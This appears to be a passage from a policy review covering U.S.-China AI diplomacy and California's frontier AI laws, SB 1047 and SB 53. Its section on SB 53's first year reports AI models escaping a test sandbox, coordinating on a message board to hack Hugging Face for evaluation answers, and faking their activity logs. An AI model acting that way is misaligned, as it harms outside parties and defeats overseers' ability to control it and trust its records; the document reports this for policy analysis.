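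The study shows that the United States kept people it had already attracted, but it provides little evidence about those who never came. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. The few who returned to China can also be important. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American startups now use.

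### Proposals for international institutions

Cuéllar attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and called it "a major diplomatic achievement" in a commentary that month, *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar 2023). He welcomed plans to test advanced models before release, a future network of national safety institutes, and an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. He hoped the report's panel would lead to a permanent body that could tell governments what AI systems can do and may soon be able to do. He also wanted "tripwires" that would subject some models to closer scrutiny.

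Cuéllar wrote that China had joined the commitment on testing, but this seems to overstate what China agreed to. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which Sheehan pointed out placed no new requirements on anyone. China also had a diplomatic reason to attend the summit, because its officials feared being excluded from international governance.

AI safety institutes spread quickly, and ten jurisdictions had one by February 2025. But many of the newer ones paid less attention to catastrophic risk, and neither France nor India mentioned loss of control when announcing theirs. The American institute lost its founding director after Donald Trump returned to office. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its core functions.

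Scientific assessment has gone better. In 2024 Hadrien Pouget and colleagues at Carnegie and elsewhere proposed two parallel efforts: a broad UN process involving governments, and an independent annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Both now exist in some form. Bengio's full report appeared in January 2025 with Chinese scientists among its advisers, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that August. Sheehan and Singer also worked with Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues on *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), which covers what AI governance could learn from climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

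Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of Carnegie argued in 2024 that governments were unlikely to create a single world authority for AI. They expected a "regime complex", a looser set of overlapping institutions with different tasks. This has been a good forecast so far. Such an arrangement can survive one government losing interest, as the American retreat from safety showed, but none of the existing bodies can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

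### Can rivals agree?

Some observers doubt that Chinese statements about safety mean much. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading AI through the economy than about the long-term dangers that preoccupy Americans. Carnegie's researchers largely agree about these priorities. Sheehan has often quoted a Communist Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and in 2024 he called binding agreements on frontier AI "a long shot".

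*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposed a modest approach called "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did. Officials and experts would share information about emerging threats and how to test for them. Americans would not have to trust Chinese promises, because detailed conversations usually show whether the other side has thought seriously about a problem. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War by sharing technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations.

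Some methods of testing for a dangerous capability can also help people build it. Sheehan would accept exchanging a technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, but would keep riskier discussions general. He would not loosen controls on chip exports in return for Chinese promises about safety, and would walk away if looser controls were all Chinese officials wanted.

This is a sensible reply to doubts about China's sincerity, because it works only to the extent that it serves each government's own interests. It does less to address the race itself. Two governments that understand each other's safety tests may still both decide that slowing down is too risky, and Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough. In 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another in a first strike.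 If they are right, falling behind for a while would be less dangerous than many officials fear.

### The slowdown debate

In May 2026, as Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Singer (2026) wrote for Carnegie that there would never be a good time for U.S.-China AI diplomacy, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. After the summit the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI.

On September 12, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slower development, but also for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". A report in the state-run *Global Times*, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quoted Chinese experts who saw both sides of the American debate as trying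 to contain China.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, think some Americans misread the reaction when they concluded that China had rejected cooperation altogether. Official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei had described China. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also said that development might need to slow, and Chinese officials had made no public statement. Sheehan and Zhuang found that many people outside government doubted Amodei's motives or the plan's feasibility without rejecting the idea. Some influential policy experts privately expressed interest in it. Those conversations are weak evidence about what Xi would accept, but they count against the claim that the subject is closed.

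Concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Jeffrey Prescott later wrote for Carnegie that the two governments and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action" at the summit. In November the governments were still moving forward with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*. Lucy Luo, a visiting researcher at Carnegie, has proposed a design for such a channel. The channel could help the two governments manage an accident, but it would not limit what companies in either country build.

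## What did the California frontier AI report recommend, and what became law?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on the safety of frontier models. Mission Local later wrote that the bill would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, keep a way to shut the models down, and undergo an annual outside audit. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical".

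Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it set the same strict standards for a large model whether or not anyone used it for something risky. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said California might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. He wanted to base those rules on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

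The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), welcomed the veto and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Senator Scott Wiener replied in a press release from his office that nobody can enforce the industry's voluntary commitments and that they rarely work out well for the public.

### The working group

Newsom asked three people for advice: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Cuéllar. Their group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. Stanford supplied 14 of the 23 contributors, Berkeley five and Carnegie four. Carnegie's role was larger than its share of the contributors, because Singer was one of the two lead writers, alongside Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. Klaus worked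 on the writing and editing, and Zittrain was a senior adviser. All of them took part as individuals.

The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter. The group kept its overall approach but added evidence that the risks had grown since March, including Anthropic's decision in May to activate stronger protections and a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. It also criticized rules based only on computing power more strongly, said more about whistleblowers who are not employees, and addressed the objection that mandatory disclosure might violate the First Amendment.

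### What counts as evidence

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy starts from what Bengio's international report calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they understand a risk may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may act too late. The California report recommends that governments accept more kinds of evidence and write rules that produce more of it.

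Evidence in medicine often comes from randomized trials, but the science of testing AI is less mature, so the authors also accept historical comparisons, simulations, and adversarial tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. They argue that governments therefore need not wait for harm to occur, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They also ask policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

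Much of the argument depends on three historical cases. The internet's designers built it for a small community of trusted users, and its security flaws became very hard to remove once it was widely used. In 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day, but policymakers kept responding to individual incidents instead of changing the design. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for campaigns that made the science look uncertain. Lawsuits eventually exposed this, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Energy companies made accurate forecasts of global warming but emphasized doubt in public.

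Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early choices are hard to undo and that outsiders need to check companies' claims. They add shorter examples, such as seat belts, to show that an industry can stay healthy under regulation. Carmakers opposed a seat belt requirement, and as late as 1984 a poll found that 65 percent of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them, but seat belts went on to save thousands of lives a year without making cars unaffordable.

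The authors say they do not mean that AI companies behave like tobacco companies, and some commenters objected that AI developers already publish much more about their risks. A more serious weakness is that none of the cases involves a government that regulated early and got it badly wrong, so although they show that delay can be very damaging, they cannot be used to judge how often early rules do more harm than good.

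### Why transparency comes first

If the main problem is missing evidence, the first step is to get it from the companies that have it. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for measures to reduce risk, and only 15 percent for the effects of their models in use. Companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so the report's authors think companies could publish more of it with little harm to trade secrets or innovation.

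Disclosure alone is not enough, because a company can mislead people or fail to notice a danger. The authors' approach, which they call "trust but verify," uses the developers' expertise but has independent people check their claims.

### From the report to SB 53

The authors endorsed no particular bill and offered principles that lawmakers could use. Within weeks, on July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, a bill he had already introduced, into a transparency measure that drew on the group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

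The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Frontier developers with less revenue have to publish only basic facts about their models, but all frontier developers must report serious incidents.

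The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, so the law relies more on embarrassment than on fines.

Legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recorded.

| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
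|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Definition of covered developers | Attorney general could adjust it | Department of Technology recommends changes to the Legislature |

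**Disclosure.** SB 53 adopted much of what the report recommended on safety practices, security and testing before release. It requires nothing on how developers acquire data, which an earlier California law partly covers, or on how people use the models, where the index had found the least transparency. It is stronger than a disclosure rule in one respect, because companies are legally required to follow their own frameworks. An if-then commitment in a framework is therefore enforceable until the company rewrites it. A company that drops a promise to pause, for example, must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

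**Outside evaluation.** The report called for more independent testing and favored a "safe harbor", legal protection for researchers who look for dangers in good faith. Companies' terms of service often prohibit such research, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for this protection in March 2024. SB 53 does not include it. Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is the most important omission, since verification was half of the report's approach.

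**Whistleblowers.** The report suggested that protection might extend to employees who report that their company has released a model in breach of its safety policy, which could be dangerous without being illegal. SB 53 largely does this by making companies' safety frameworks binding and by protecting warnings of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments that narrowed it. "Illusion" is a little too strong, because other employees can still use an older state law to report violations of SB 53.

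The report recommended requiring developers to report AI incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It proposed a narrow definition of incidents at first, so that minor reports would not bury serious ones, with regular reviews to widen it. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and members of the public can also file reports. SB 53 follows the report's advice to define incidents narrowly, but it gives no agency the power to expand the definition, which the report had suggested lawmakers consider.

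The report advised against using ordinary measures of company size to decide which developers to regulate, because small developers can build very capable models. It also advised against using training compute alone, because compute predicts risk poorly, though it might serve as a first filter before tests of what a model can do. SB 53 uses compute and revenue. The revenue threshold spares start-ups a burden they may be unable to afford, but a well-funded new company could train a dangerous model and avoid most of the duties. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that it ignored smaller models, applies just as well to SB 53, which he signed. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year.

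### The first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had presented it as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. The law's hardest test so far came that summer, when OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The models escaped the evaluation environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the evaluation's answers. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack.

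OpenAI did not have to report the incident to the state. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold". Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The wording seems less clear than that, because OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, and investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

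The law was meant to produce evidence, but it failed to do so in the most important case of its first year. The public found out because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the attack. The outside investigators had only the access OpenAI gave them, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The California report is partly responsible because it recommended starting with a narrow definition. But the report expected officials to revise that definition as they learned more, and they now have to wait for the Legislature to do it.

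It is also uncertain whether companies meet the law's other requirements. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the attack. Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law, but later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nobody can test that claim, and Wiener wrote both bills and was running for Congress. SB 1047's annual audits would at least have required some outside scrutiny.

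OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger SB 53. The company proposed that the law cover conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This change would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not a separate incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

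Newsom has moved back toward parts of the bill he vetoed. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new California laws on auditing. One creates a class of state-approved auditors whom developers may hire, and the other sets standards for AI auditors from 2029. Neither law makes audits mandatory. In September 2026, however, Newsom ordered officials to prepare recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors inside companies, kill switches and broader incident reporting. Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

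Singer, Cuéllar and eleven others returned to SB 53 that November in a Carnegie report, *Trust but Verify* (2026). They call the law a critical first step that should not be "the final chapter", and want California to improve outside evaluation, make sure the state learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Cuéllar did his work on the report before he joined Anthropic, which had supported SB 53.

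### Too slow or too burdensome?

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring too high a standard of proof before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for evidence to delay regulation. They thought AI regulation should aim first to help people identify and study the risks.

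The California Report on Frontier AI Policy agrees with much of this. It uses the same two industries as warnings, and several of its authors, including Cuéllar, wrote in *Science* in July 2025 that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. The remaining dispute is over how much to require of companies in the meantime. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they handle catastrophic risks but does not say how low those risks must be, so a company could publish a weak framework, follow it and comply with the law. Transparency is a reasonable start if stronger rules can follow quickly, but the summer's incidents suggest that the models may be developing faster than the Legislature can respond.

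Before the working group published anything, Cuéllar had warned against both a laissez-faire approach to AI and overregulation. He did so in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), written with computer scientists including Jeff Dean of Google and David Patterson of Berkeley. The paper also argued that AI practitioners should work deliberately for the common good.

Business groups and some members of Congress object that state rules hold back innovation and may force companies to follow a different set in every state. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy responds that states should align their rules, avoid duplicate reporting and leave room for federal law. The objection is weak against SB 53, because the largest developers already published safety frameworks and can easily afford the paperwork. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, which limits the conflict between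 states for now. The objection would be stronger against a bill that required audits or delayed releases, especially if each state chose different tests.

### Federal opposition

Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation when the California report came out, according to Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*. Two weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Wiener called the order outrageous in an interview with Broadband Breakfast.

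Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not an executive order. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Two months later, Moses still considered the task force a threat to California's existing laws and to any binding safety standard the state might adopt. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes the federal government as having actively opposed state rules, even as several states converge on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

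SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and state officials can let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following federal rules that are at least as strict. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy accepts federal action that gives consumers comparable protection, but its tobacco case study warns that weak federal rules once blocked stronger state ones. ARI has the same concern about making SB 53 the national standard, and quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, its disclosure rules would apply nationwide, but California could no longer require audits or make companies report an incident like the one at Hugging Face.
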